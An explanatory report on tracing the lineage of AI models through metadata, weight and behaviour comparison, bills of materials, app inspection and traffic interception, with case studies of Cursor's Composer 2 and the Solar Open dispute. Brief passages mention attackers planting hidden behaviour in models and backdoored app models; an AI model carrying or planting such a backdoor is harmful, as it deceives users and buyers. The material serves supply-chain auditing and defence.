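The map of descent could in principle be built from Hugging Face's `base_model` tag, where uploaders can name a model's parent, but most models lack the tag. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it on only 568,496 of 1,922,385 models (29.6%), and only 7.1% named a training dataset. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) also reported that under 30% of models name a parent.

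The 70% figure overstates the problem. Some of those models have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, and many others are probably experiments that nobody uses. But popular models have gaps too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) found no statement of how makers had derived more than half of the 317,133 language models it examined, including some with many downloads.

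Counting the tags is much easier than checking whether they are right. Uploaders fill them in by hand, and even honest uploaders can be vague. The descriptions of Microsoft's orca-2-13b and the research group LMSYS's vicuna-7b-v1.1 name Llama as the base without giving the version, and Hugging Face's family tree includes neither model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), which traced family trees across 1.86 million models, found that the descriptions that might fill such gaps become shorter from parent to child and rely more on templates and automatically generated text.

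If a derived model has no tag, a search that starts from the flawed base model misses the untagged model and everything derived from it. Models that have been through at least two rounds of derivation can be missed this way, and they account for 7% of downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

A model's configuration file, which software reads to set up the architecture before loading the weights, sometimes names the parent model. Ajibode and colleagues reproduce the file from `bigjoedata/rockchatbot`, which still contains the line `"_name_or_path": "microsoft/DialoGPT-small"`. Anyone can delete or change this line, so it can help identify a parent but is weak proof of descent.

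Their own method uses only the names of the settings in the file and the repository's tags. Fine-tuners tend to remove general settings such as `temperature` and add task-specific ones such as `problem_type`, while quantizers add settings for precision. A classifier trained on these patterns fills in how each model was derived. This raised the number of lineage chains with a known type of derivation at each step from 31,795 to 131,788, though the extra chains depend on the classifier's predictions. The method labels links already supplied by other evidence, so it doesn't find unknown parents.

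A base-model tag also covers only some of the ways one model can affect another. Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Model Maps*, distinguish 13 kinds of dependency, only one of which involves reusing weights. In others, a model writes or filters training data for its successor, or grades the answers. The team traced 15 model families by hand and recorded 2,778 dependencies, some of them nine steps back from the finished model. In one case, Anthropic had accidentally trained an early version of Claude 4 on false statements generated by Claude 3, and the new model then repeated them. Comparing weights would not reveal where that fault came from, so the database should record the kind of each link between models.

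The database should allow a model to have several parents, because merging combines multiple models into one. Horwitz and colleagues propose a graph in which each model is a point and each arrow is a change to the weights, such as fine-tuning or quantization. Their first version, built from declared parents, has about 63,000 models.

### Recovering family trees from the weights

When nobody has declared a model's parent, it may still be possible to identify it from the weights. Horwitz and colleagues developed a method for this, called MoTHer, in 2024. It has to work out which models are directly related, and then which one came first.

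For the first part, it measures how far apart two models' weights are. In each layer it subtracts one model's weights from the other's and takes the length of the difference, then averages over the L layers:

distance(u, v) = (1/L) × Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between two models in the tree, and it was smallest between parents and their children. For models that differ by an adapter, MoTHer instead uses the rank of the difference between their weights, because common adapters restrict this rank. The rank is roughly the number of independent directions in which the weights have moved.

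Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model is the parent. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by outliers:

kurtosis = average of (w − μ)⁴ / (average of (w − μ)²)²

where w is a weight and μ is the mean. Eight weights of which four are −1 and four are 1 have a kurtosis of 1. If six of them are 0 and the other two are −1 and 1, the kurtosis is 4. The team found that kurtosis rises almost steadily while a model learns from broad data and falls almost steadily during fine-tuning on a narrow task. A fine-tune should therefore have a lower value than its parent.

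Suppose models A and B are close, B and C are close, and A and C are further apart. The links are then A–B and B–C. If A has the highest kurtosis, B probably descends from A, and C from B. If B has the highest, A and C are probably both fine-tunes of B.

With more models, the two kinds of evidence can conflict. MoTHer adds a penalty of 0.3 times the average distance to any link that runs against the order of kurtosis. It then finds the set of links with the lowest total distance, including penalties, that gives every model except the root exactly one parent.

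The researchers tested MoTHer on more than 500 models, mostly image classifiers. They counted a link as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 94% on families made by full fine-tuning, 96% to 100% on those made with adapters, and 90% within each family that mixed the two. It fell to 79% on a larger tree of 121 models over five generations. Quantizing half the models reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. On five real versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, MoTHer recovered every link but one, identifying version 1.4 as a child of 1.3 when the two were siblings.

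These results are good, but the researchers helped the method by specifying whether each model came from broad training or narrow fine-tuning, and how many separate families to look for. MoTHer also assumes each model has a single parent, so it doesn't handle merged models properly. And it compares every pair, which for 2.9 million models would mean about 4.3 trillion comparisons, or somewhat fewer if it skips pairs with different architectures.

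Someone can also defeat a direct comparison of weights by reordering the neurons inside a layer and rearranging the connecting weights to match. The model still computes exactly the same thing, but its weights no longer line up with the original's. Horwitz and colleagues name this as a main obstacle to searching by weights, and suggest that comparing the models' behavior could get around it.

### LLM DNA

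Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, reduce a model's behaviour to a short list of numbers. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model 600 fixed prompts, 100 from each of six public test sets.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding with a separate model, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Join the 600 embeddings end to end into one very long list.
4. Multiply this list by a fixed matrix of random numbers to get a much shorter one, the model's "DNA".

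The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees that the random matrix will very probably keep the distances between models almost unchanged. The required length of the list grows only with the logarithm of the number of models, so going from the 305 models in the study to three million would require a list about 2.6 times as long for the same guarantee.

Storing one short list per model could make a very large collection searchable, using the same kind of nearest-neighbour search that BinaryAI uses for functions. Adding a model requires only its own 600 answers, since the existing entries stay the same. The method also works across different architectures and tokenizers, and on models available only through a server.

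To test the method, Wu and colleagues took 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs, and trained a classifier on 80% of them. The classifier was right about 93% of the time on the rest, compared with 74% for an earlier method. Prompts made of random words worked just as well. The vectors also suggest what the two models with vague descriptions descend from, since vicuna-7b-v1.1 lay among the base versions of Llama and orca-2-13b among the chat versions.

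However, each test used only about 33 pairs, half of them related, whereas in a real search almost every model in the database is unrelated to the one being identified. The published precision and recall imply that the classifier wrongly linked roughly one unrelated pair in ten. At that rate, one search of Hugging Face would return about 300,000 false matches. The researchers suspect that some of these errors may be real relationships that nobody documented, and a stricter threshold would remove many others. Still, LLM DNA seems better suited to shortlisting models for closer comparison than to naming the parent.

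Unlike weight distance, it also can't measure how many generations separate two models. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on just ten maths examples moved its DNA by 0.69, and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80. The distance doesn't show which of two models came first, either. Release dates help, since a parent must exist before its child, but a Hugging Face creation date records only when someone uploaded that copy.

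### What a hash proves

A matching hash confirms that two files are identical, so everything the database records about one applies to the other. It doesn't show how the files were made. An attacker could break into a developer's training cluster and plant a hidden behaviour in the model. The developer would then publish the file with a correct hash and even a valid signature, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out. Repeating the training wouldn't expose the tampering, because even untampered training never gives the same weights twice.

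Some later steps are repeatable, including many kinds of quantization and format conversion. If quickquant published its exact settings and software versions, the database's builders could quantize Heron-7B themselves and compare the hashes. A match would confirm that quickquant's version came from Heron-7B without any statistics, but the builders couldn't check the fine-tune this way.

The database has to rely on what the developer declares about training. *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes a standard record for these declarations, which the open-source project Apache Sourcelume is creating. A developer lists the datasets and marks the disclosure as complete, partial or undisclosed. The project doesn't certify that the list is true, but others can check and compare a public record more easily than a paragraph in a paper.

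### Closed models

A closed model has no public weights, so its record has no file hash, no weight features and often no architecture. The record can hold only the model's observed behaviour and its name, which is just the provider's claim. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one in the published safety report. The closest they found was Replicate, a hosting service that identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available.

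The recorded answers need a date, the exact model name requested, the hosting service and the settings, because answers from `gpt-5` through Azure in March don't necessarily describe `gpt-5` through OpenAI in June. The builders also need to repeat the prompts regularly, because they can't query a snapshot after the provider has withdrawn it.

People building a reference database may not always have permission to do so. Six of the nine providers in the study have terms that forbid benchmarking or restrict competitive use so broadly that they might cover this work. Cohere, which earned the second-most points for transparency, explicitly forbids using its service for benchmarking.

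## Checking what the vendor declares and what the application contains

Once a database exists, the investigator needs something from the application to look up in it. The easiest step is to ask the vendor for a bill of materials. The investigator can next open the files shipped with the application, then read its code and watch its network traffic. Any of these steps can produce a model's name without a comparison of weights or behaviour, although the name is often just text that somebody typed.

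### How a bill of materials records a model

Two formats are in wide use, CycloneDX and SPDX, and both can describe models. CycloneDX 1.7 became an international standard in December 2025, as Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) records. The company behind the fictitious fine-tune of Heron-7B could describe it in CycloneDX like this:

```
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "publisher": "clinicsoft",
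  "name": "triage-chat",
  "version": "1.0",
  "purl": "pkg:huggingface/clinicsoft/triage-chat@91d3f8…",
  "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "e98b…" }],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "heron-7b",
      "purl": "pkg:huggingface/northlab/heron-7b@4f1c9a…"
    }]
  }
}
```

The `version` field holds the vendor's own name for the release. The package URL (`purl`) is more useful because it ends in a commit ID, and the hash lets a buyer check that the file in the application is the one the vendor listed. The base model goes under `pedigree.ancestors`, which can hold several entries if the model is a merge.

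Vendors can leave out most of this. The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* describes version 2.0 of a text-to-speech model and lists its base as "base-phoneme-model", version 0.9.0, but includes no hash or package URL for either. A vendor who copied this record's format would give the buyer two names and two version numbers that might not match anything in a database.

SPDX has had a profile for AI models since version 3.0, released on 16 April 2024, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). A model's record has fields for its name, version and download location. Separate statements record lineage by linking two records, such as "triage-chat `descendantOf` heron-7b". SPDX's *RelationshipType* lists no link specifically for fine-tuning, so a fine-tune and a quantized copy can end up with the same label. A vendor also doesn't have to state the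 base model, because the conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* require only two links for each model, both to its licence.

A scanner that follows only dependency links would miss a model attached to the application with SPDX's `hasDataFile`. SPDX gives an AI model file as an example of something to attach this way, and specifies that the link does not imply dependency.

### What governments ask for

The most detailed official guidance on models is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May 2026. It lists thirteen elements for each model, including the version, the producer, a hash of the weights or model file, and an identifier such as a package URL or commit.

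The agencies put the base model under "model description", together with the model's capabilities and limitations, and free text like this is hard for a scanner to use. Elsewhere they ask for a dependency relationship that shows when one component largely derives from another. A vendor who fills in both would give buyers a usable link to the base model.

A vendor that only calls a hosted model has no file to hash, and the agencies tell it to mark the hash as unknown. They also want the list to cover the outside services the system uses, which should at least reveal the provider.

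The guidance is voluntary. In *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis contrasts it with parallel duties under the EU AI Act that will be binding once they take effect.

The general SBOM guidance from CISA and its partners adds no fields for AI software and lets vendors exclude "non-code files". Weights are data, so a vendor could arguably leave out the model and still meet the minimum. CISA wants buyers to be able to conclude that a new vulnerability in a component doesn't affect them if the component isn't on the list. But when the vulnerability is in a model, a buyer can't safely conclude this without asking whether the list covers weight files. CISA does ask vendors to say whether missing information is unknown or withheld, which makes it easier to find out.

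The EU's Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. Its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM has to cover at least the top-level dependencies, but manufacturers don't have to give it to customers. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) sets technical requirements for SBOMs in its guideline TR-03183-2. A buyer who wants the model's commit and base will probably still have to require them in the contract.

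### How complete the lists are

The largest measurement comes from Erfan and colleagues, who generated the 97,940 records mentioned earlier with a tool from OWASP, a software-security non-profit. The tool gives each record a score out of 100. It divides the fields into five categories and calculates

category score = (fields present / fields in the category) × weight

The tool gives model documentation a weight of 30, outside links 10 and each of the other three categories 20. It adds the category scores and deducts a penalty if important fields are missing.

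The mean score was 54.31, which makes the lists look better than they are. Even the worst-documented model scored 46.6, largely because the tool fills in the format, name and version automatically. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 of them (0.22%) had a meaningful one. About 39% listed a dataset and 17% listed technical limitations.

The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Eleven fields, including intended use, were empty in every record, although many model descriptions on Hugging Face discuss intended use. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may affect which fields appear.

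The score doesn't show whether a record is useful for tracing vulnerabilities. It counts neither the base model nor a hash of the weights, so a record could get full marks without helping anyone find a model derived from Heron-7B. Researchers also generated these records from public pages, so vendors' own lists for finished applications could be better or worse.

### What a signature proves

Publishers can sign a model so that others can check where it came from. The signing tool typically hashes every file in the model's folder and signs the list of hashes with the publisher's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. If the weight file in an application has a valid signature from northlab, and the investigator is sure the key belongs to northlab, the file is a genuine northlab release.

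Like a hash, a signature can't show how northlab trained the model or identify its parent model. Clinicsoft can sign triage-chat with its own key, and the signature will be valid whether or not clinicsoft mentions Heron-7B. If a vendor quantizes or converts a model that northlab signed, northlab's signature will no longer match, even though the vendor may have done nothing wrong.

Vendors can sign the bill of materials. CISA says a signature assures the buyer that the list is unchanged since its author created it, and treats accuracy and completeness as separate questions. A list that omits the model can therefore have a valid signature. CISA suggests using binary analysis to look for missing components.

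Some researchers want to create the record during training instead. Erfan and colleagues describe one such system, AIBoMGen, which produces a signed record of the datasets, environment and file hashes. A buyer could trust what it records about the parent model more than an account written after training, but AIBoMGen can't supply records for the millions of models that already exist.

### Finding the model files

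File size is a good first clue when searching a desktop installer for a language model. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 GB at 16-bit precision and about 3.5 GB at 4-bit, far more than most other files in an application.

An Android app is a compressed archive that anyone can unpack, and *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) reports that most models are in the `assets` or `res/raw` folder. *SoK*, a survey of AI on phones by Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), notes that common endings for model files on phones include `.tflite` for Google's LiteRT, `.mlmodel` for Apple's Core ML and `.pte` for ExecuTorch.

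File extensions are not enough to identify a model's format. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports a manual check of 100 apps with models, 24 of which followed no clear naming convention. The most common extension in both app markets it tabulated was `.bin`, which doesn't indicate a specific format. Checking the first few bytes of the file is more reliable. A GGUF file, the usual format for running language models on personal computers, starts with the letters "GGUF", and a LiteRT file has "TFL3" just after the start. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, has no such marker, so the investigator has to try opening the file with an ONNX reader.

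Server software often comes as a container image, which is a stack of layers that each add, change or delete files. The investigator should search every layer, because a file that one layer deletes is still present in the layer below. If the developer downloaded the model with Hugging Face's standard library, the folder name may give the answer directly:

`models--northlab--heron-7b/snapshots/4f1c9a…/`

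This contains the publisher, the repository and the commit.

Many applications download the model only when they first run. A container's start-up command or settings may then hold the model's repository name. If they don't also specify a commit, two customers who installed the same image in different months could be running different weights. Phone apps also download models this way, to keep the installation package small. The mobile app in *Less Is More* (2026) uses Google's Gemma 4 E2B, a file of 2,583 MB. So the investigator should check the installation package, then use the AI feature and check the device again.

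### What headers and configuration files contain

The investigator should read the beginning of a model file before loading it, because some older formats can carry code that runs when the file is loaded, as in the malicious Hugging Face models mentioned earlier.

**Safetensors**, the usual format on Hugging Face, starts with a number that gives the length of the header. The header itself is readable text with an entry for every block of weights, for example:

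`"model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight": {"dtype": "BF16", "shape": [4096, 4096], "data_offsets": [0, 33554432]}`

This is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix in the first layer, stored at two bytes per weight (4,096 × 4,096 × 2 = 33,554,432 bytes). If the layer numbers run from 0 to 31, the model has 32 layers. The investigator can work out most of the architecture this way without reading any weights. The files have room for free-form notes, but many use it only to record the framework.

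**GGUF** headers usually contain more. They have fields for the model's name, organisation, architecture, precision and licence, and normally include the whole tokenizer. Optional fields hold each base model's name and repository, which the conversion software can fill in from the original model's description. A GGUF file with these fields intact may be the best-labelled model an investigator finds.

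**ONNX** files record the software that produced them, a version number and the full sequence of operations. They contain little information about who trained the model, unless the developer added notes. The blocks of weights sometimes keep their original names, but export tools often replace these with generated ones.

Besides the `_name_or_path` line discussed earlier, two separate configuration files can help. An adapter made with PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, has an `adapter_config.json` file with a field for the base model, which the software uses to load the right weights. Vendors have some reason to keep this field accurate, since an adapter attached to the wrong base won't work properly. Mergekit, a popular merging tool, leaves a file that lists the models it combined. The tokenizer files are also worth saving for a later comparison.

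All of this is easy to change. The table shows what an investigator can still use after some common changes:

| Change | Hash of the file | Header and configuration | Shapes of the layers | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming the file | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Editing the labels | Different | Possibly false | Same | Same |
| Converting to another format | Different | Partly rewritten | Mostly the same | Same or nearly so, possibly reordered |
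| Quantizing | Different | Partly rewritten | Mostly the same | Approximate |
| Encrypting | Different | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden until the application loads them |

Hashing each block of weights separately gets around edited labels, but not around quantization.

To spot encrypted files, Sun and colleagues used entropy, a measure of how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values:

H = −Σ p(b) × log₂ p(b)

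where p(b) is the share of bytes with value b. If every value is equally common, H is 8, the maximum. Encrypted models came out very close to 8, while ordinary ones were typically between 3.5 and 7.5. The team set the threshold at 7.99 and excluded compressed files, which also score high. Quantized weights pack more information into each byte than the models of 2020 did, so the range for ordinary files may be higher now.

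Encryption protects a model on disk, but the application normally has to decrypt it to run it. An investigator who controls the device can sometimes copy the decrypted model from memory, if the law and the licence allow it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of 71 papers by Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, found that half of the proposed defences aim to prevent theft of the model. Vendors that adopt these defences will also make inspection harder for honest buyers.

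### Models found on phones

The largest of these studies is now dated. In 2020, Sun and colleagues scanned 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese markets and found 1,468 that ran models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) left their models unprotected, so anyone could copy them out of the app package. By reading the phone's memory while the apps were running, the team also extracted models from 66% of the apps that did protect them.

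The scanner ModelXRay combined file endings, folder names and file sizes with a search for known machine-learning libraries. On a test set of 219 apps with models and 219 without, it missed 30 of the apps with models and wrongly flagged none of the others, giving a recall of 86% and a precision of 100%. All 30 missed apps used libraries that weren't in its dictionary, a weakness that also limits scanners for ordinary libraries.

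Eighteen distinct models that the team recovered from memory were used in 347 apps, because developers had bought the same face-recognition or card-reading kits. When vendors reuse a file unchanged, a single hash can identify hundreds of affected applications. It is less clear how well this works for language models, which vendors are more likely to fine-tune or quantize.

*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, November 2026) covers newer software, but it studies Apple's own models, not those in third-party apps. The researchers collected 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple system software and devices, and could read learned parameters directly in 368 of them. They could convert only 155 of 855 compiled bundles into a form that Apple's public tools could load and run.

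Some of Apple's models had barely changed in years. Four text-message filters from an iPhone X running iOS 16.7 were byte-for-byte identical to files in iOS 26.1. Three Apple TV bundles had the same weight files as their iPhone counterparts but a different internal build label. Hashing the whole bundle would have made these look like different models, which is a good reason to hash the weights separately.

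### Source code and network traffic

An application that doesn't contain a model file may still contain the model's name. Developers usually write that name and the address of the hosting service into the code or a settings file. Anyone can search public code for the name of a flawed model, and an investigator can often recover such names and addresses from a compiled app.

Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) automated this for Android in *LLMAID*. Their tool unpacks an app and collects the names of its packages, libraries and data files, along with any web addresses. It then uses a language model to identify which of these relate to AI and what they do. For example, the package name `com.google.mlkit.vision.objects` indicates Google's object-detection kit, and the address `https://api.openai.com/v1/` indicates a model hosted by OpenAI. Precision and recall were both above 90% in a check of apps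 already known to use AI. A buyer can use the results to decide which vendors to question, but the tool identifies only the kind of AI, not the model's version.

A model's name in the code doesn't prove that the application uses it, because old names can stay there long after the developers have switched to another model. Seven language models appeared in the code of the *Less Is More* app during its development. The developers never ran four of them, and only two were available to users in the final version.

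Network traffic gives better evidence of what the application is doing now. The investigator runs a proxy, a program that relays and records traffic between the application and the internet. The traffic is normally encrypted, so the investigator has to make the computer trust the proxy's certificate. Requests to a model often include a field with the model's name.

Some applications block connections through a proxy. Others send everything to the vendor's server, which then calls the model. In that case, the investigator sees only the traffic between the application and the vendor's server, and the vendor can remove or replace the model's name before the response reaches the customer.

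### Cursor's Composer 2

The best-known discovery of this kind happened in March 2026, when Anysphere released Composer 2 for its coding tool Cursor. According to VentureBeat, the company described the model as "frontier-level coding intelligence" and didn't mention another developer's model. Co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained Composer 2 only on code, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 44.2 for the previous version.

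Within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn had sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy on a local machine and found this identifier in an outgoing request:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

The first part follows the naming scheme of Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, and refers to Anysphere's account there. `kimi-k2p5` is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, with "p" for the decimal point. `rl` stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its better attempts at tasks. `0317` is probably a date, 17 March, and `s515` may be a saved point in the training run. `fast` matches the faster of the two versions Cursor sold.

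Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" and suggested that Cursor should at least have renamed it. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception in the previous version, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it again, so a customer who tried it a little earlier or later would have found nothing.

Cursor confirmed the finding within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice-president of developer education, said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Sanger wrote, "It was a miss to not mention the Kimi base", and promised to name the next model's base from the start.

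In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

Press accounts differ on two details. The Decoder credits Moonshot employees with the discovery, while VentureBeat credits Fynn and describes the method. The House chairmen also attribute it to an independent developer, so VentureBeat's version seems more likely. The Decoder reports Robinson's figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", and VentureBeat reports it as a quarter of the total compute. If VentureBeat is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power for its own training as went into the base.

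The identifier was correct about the base but a poor description of the model. It contains only `rl`, for reinforcement learning, while Moonshot's statement also mentions "continued pretraining", which is further training on a large body of data and can change a model considerably. Sanger's remark about code was also incomplete, because it can apply only to Cursor's own training. Kimi K2.5 is a general model that also handles images and video.

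The label was also just text that someone at Anysphere had chosen. If they had called the model `composer-2-fast`, the same interception would have revealed nothing about Moonshot. Fynn's finding became solid evidence only when both companies confirmed it.

Even with that confirmation, a customer worried about a flaw in Kimi K2.5 couldn't tell from the identifier whether Composer 2 also had it. Cursor's training might have removed the flaw, weakened it or left it untouched. Robinson's figure doesn't settle this either, because it measures the share of computing power used to train the base, not how much of the base's behaviour remains.

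## Comparing the weights when the model file is available

Fynn's label for Composer 2 needed confirmation from both companies. Someone with the weights of Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 could have checked the connection directly, since renaming a model doesn't change its weights and further training rarely removes the evidence of their origin.

Comparing weights needs no help from the vendor. The hard part is choosing a similarity measure, because some are high even for unrelated models, and others drop almost to zero after a trivial change to a copy.

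### Identical files and identical tensors

If the hash of the whole file isn't in the database, the investigator can hash each tensor (block of weights) separately. This can still find matches when the labels were edited or a vendor trained only part of the model. If clinicsoft had trained only the last eight of Heron-7B's 32 layers, the tensors in the other 24 would still have the same hashes as northlab's.

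Two models trained separately will practically never share a large tensor by chance, so a single match is strong evidence of copying. Matches between small tensors need more care, since some of these tensors start training with every value set to 1.

Quantized copies fail this test, and so do most fine-tunes, because ordinary fine-tuning changes at least a few values in most tensors. The investigator then has to measure how close the weights are.

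### Similarity of matching tensors

The simplest measure is the cosine similarity that BinaryAI uses for its embeddings. The investigator writes each tensor as one long list of numbers, a and b, and calculates

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The weights in a large matrix are usually spread around zero, with about as many positive as negative. If two such matrices are unrelated, the positive and negative products of their corresponding weights mostly cancel, so their cosine similarity is close to 0.

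*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 588 pairs of unrelated models. The average score was 0.034, and no pair reached 0.5. Three light fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B all scored above 0.99 against their base. However, the score fell to about 0.5 after further training on 500 billion tokens (units of text) or more, and to 0.03 or less when developers had cut the model down. So a high score across the large matrices is good evidence of a connection, but a low one doesn't rule it out.

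A high similarity score also means little if unrelated models get one too. In January 2026, a Korean company faced a public accusation based on weights that score high even between unrelated models.

### The Solar Open dispute

Solar Open 100B is a language model from Upstage, a start-up in Seoul. Upstage was one of five teams in a South Korean government programme to build domestic foundation models, and the Ministry of Science and ICT required the teams to train from scratch, starting from random weights. Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the Korean company Sionic AI, published an analysis on social media suggesting that Upstage had instead fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from China's Zhipu. The trade publication KoreaTechDesk reported that his evidence was a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' normalisation layers.

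A normalisation layer scales the numbers passing through a model to a standard size and then multiplies each one by its own weight. In both models, each of these layers has 4,096 weights. The weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training, so they aren't spread around zero like those in a large matrix.

This makes a high cosine almost inevitable. Suppose two lists of 4,096 numbers are independent, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.18. The average product of two matching entries is 1 × 1 = 1. The average square of an entry is the squared mean plus the variance, or 1 + 0.18². The expected cosine is therefore about

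1 / (1 + 0.18²) = 1 / 1.0324 ≈ 0.969

That is almost exactly the figure in the accusation, though the two lists share only their mean. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the cosine would be 0.99.

The Pearson correlation avoids this problem by subtracting each list's own mean before doing the same calculation, so it measures whether the two lists rise and fall in the same places. For the independent lists, it would usually be within about 1/√4,096 ≈ 0.016 of zero.

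Upstage replied on 2 January with a public session in Seoul. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and a record of the model's error during training. The error started high and fell gradually, as it would in a model that began with random weights. Kim compared the accusation to claiming that one English dictionary had copied another because both use the same alphabet. Upstage also presented a correlation analysis that found no shared pattern. The ministry confirmed it would verify the model again before an evaluation in mid-January.

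KoreaTechDesk also reports that only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched GLM's, which would make the rest unique. This looks like a misunderstanding. The figure is probably the share of Solar Open's parameters that are normalisation weights, not the share that matched. The model has 48 layers, each with two sets of 4,096 normalisation weights, which gives 393,216 in total, or about 0.0004% of its 100 billion parameters.

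The accuser then withdrew the argument. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* compares the disputed pair with a known fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, called INTELLECT-3, and with Phi-3.5-MoE, which Microsoft developed independently. These are the results for the layer with the highest cosine in each pair:

| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3 | Base and fine-tune | about 1.0 | about 1.0 |
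| GLM-4.5-Air and Solar Open | Disputed | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | about 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |
| Solar Open and Phi-3.5-MoE | Unrelated | about 0.99 | 0.01–0.02 |

The cosine can't separate Solar Open from a model that nobody suspects of copying. The correlation separates the real fine-tune from all the others.

Sionic AI also checked whether INTELLECT-3's developers had frozen the normalisation weights, which would have made the match less informative. They hadn't, as fine-tuning had changed more than 90% of the values in the first three layers. But it had changed fewer than 10% in each layer from the fourteenth on, so counting identical values would also have revealed this fine-tune.

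The analysis also checks whether Upstage copied layers into different positions. It compares every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM and finds an average cosine similarity of 0.950 for layers in the same position and 0.940 for all other pairs. The average correlations are 0.013 and 0.011, respectively. If Upstage had fine-tuned GLM, layers in the same position should be clearly more similar than the other pairs.

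The published figures of 96.8% and 0.99 probably describe different selections of layers. Sionic AI gives 0.99 as the figure behind the original accusation, but its charts show that value only at the top of a range from 0.94 to 0.99. Ko's 96.8% falls inside the range, so it may be an average over some of the layers, though neither account gives the calculation. The revised analysis is also inconsistent, because it lists a standard deviation of 0.0012 between layers when a single layer at 0.99 would raise it to about 0.006. The third decimal place is therefore doubtful, but the difference between correlations of 0.02 and 1.0 is far too large for this to matter.

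An investigator should find out how unrelated models score on a measure before treating any score as evidence. These models should have a similar architecture, and the comparison should use the same kind of weights. A known fine-tune is also useful because it shows how a real match scores.

### Why the same model can have different weights

A low score needs just as much care, because anyone can change a model's weights without changing what it computes. Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which calculates thousands of intermediate values, called hidden units, and then combines them. Here is a block with one input x and two hidden units:

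output = 2 × max(0, 3x) + 5 × max(0, x)

The incoming weights are 3 and 1, and the outgoing weights are 2 and 5. If x is 1, the output is 2 × 3 + 5 × 1 = 11.

Swapping the two units gives incoming weights of 1 and 3 and outgoing weights of 5 and 2. The output is still 5 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 11, and it is also unchanged for every other x. But the cosine similarity between the old list of weights (3, 1, 2, 5) and the new one (1, 3, 5, 2) is only 26/39, or about 0.67.

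Rescaling also changes the weights without changing the output. Doubling the first unit's incoming weight to 6 and halving its outgoing weight to 1 still gives 1 × 6 + 5 × 1 = 11.

Someone can put the 14,336 hidden units in a Llama-3.1-8B feed-forward block in any order without training anything. They can also reorder parts of the attention mechanism, which combines information from different words, and the main channels that carry numbers from layer to layer. When Tang and colleagues reordered all three, the model's cosine similarity to the original fell from 1 to 0.043.

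This also limits what the correlation shows about Solar Open. If someone reordered GLM's main channels, its normalisation weights would be reordered too. Their correlation with the original would fall to about zero while their cosine similarity stayed high, as in the disputed pair. In one set of layers, Solar Open's normalisation weights average 0.3 to 0.4, while GLM's average about 1.0. Reordering alone can't explain that difference because it leaves averages unchanged, but rescaling could. So the revised analysis removes the evidence of copying without proving that Upstage trained from scratch. Sionic AI reaches the same conclusion and recommends more robust methods. Upstage's training logs and checkpoints are more direct evidence.

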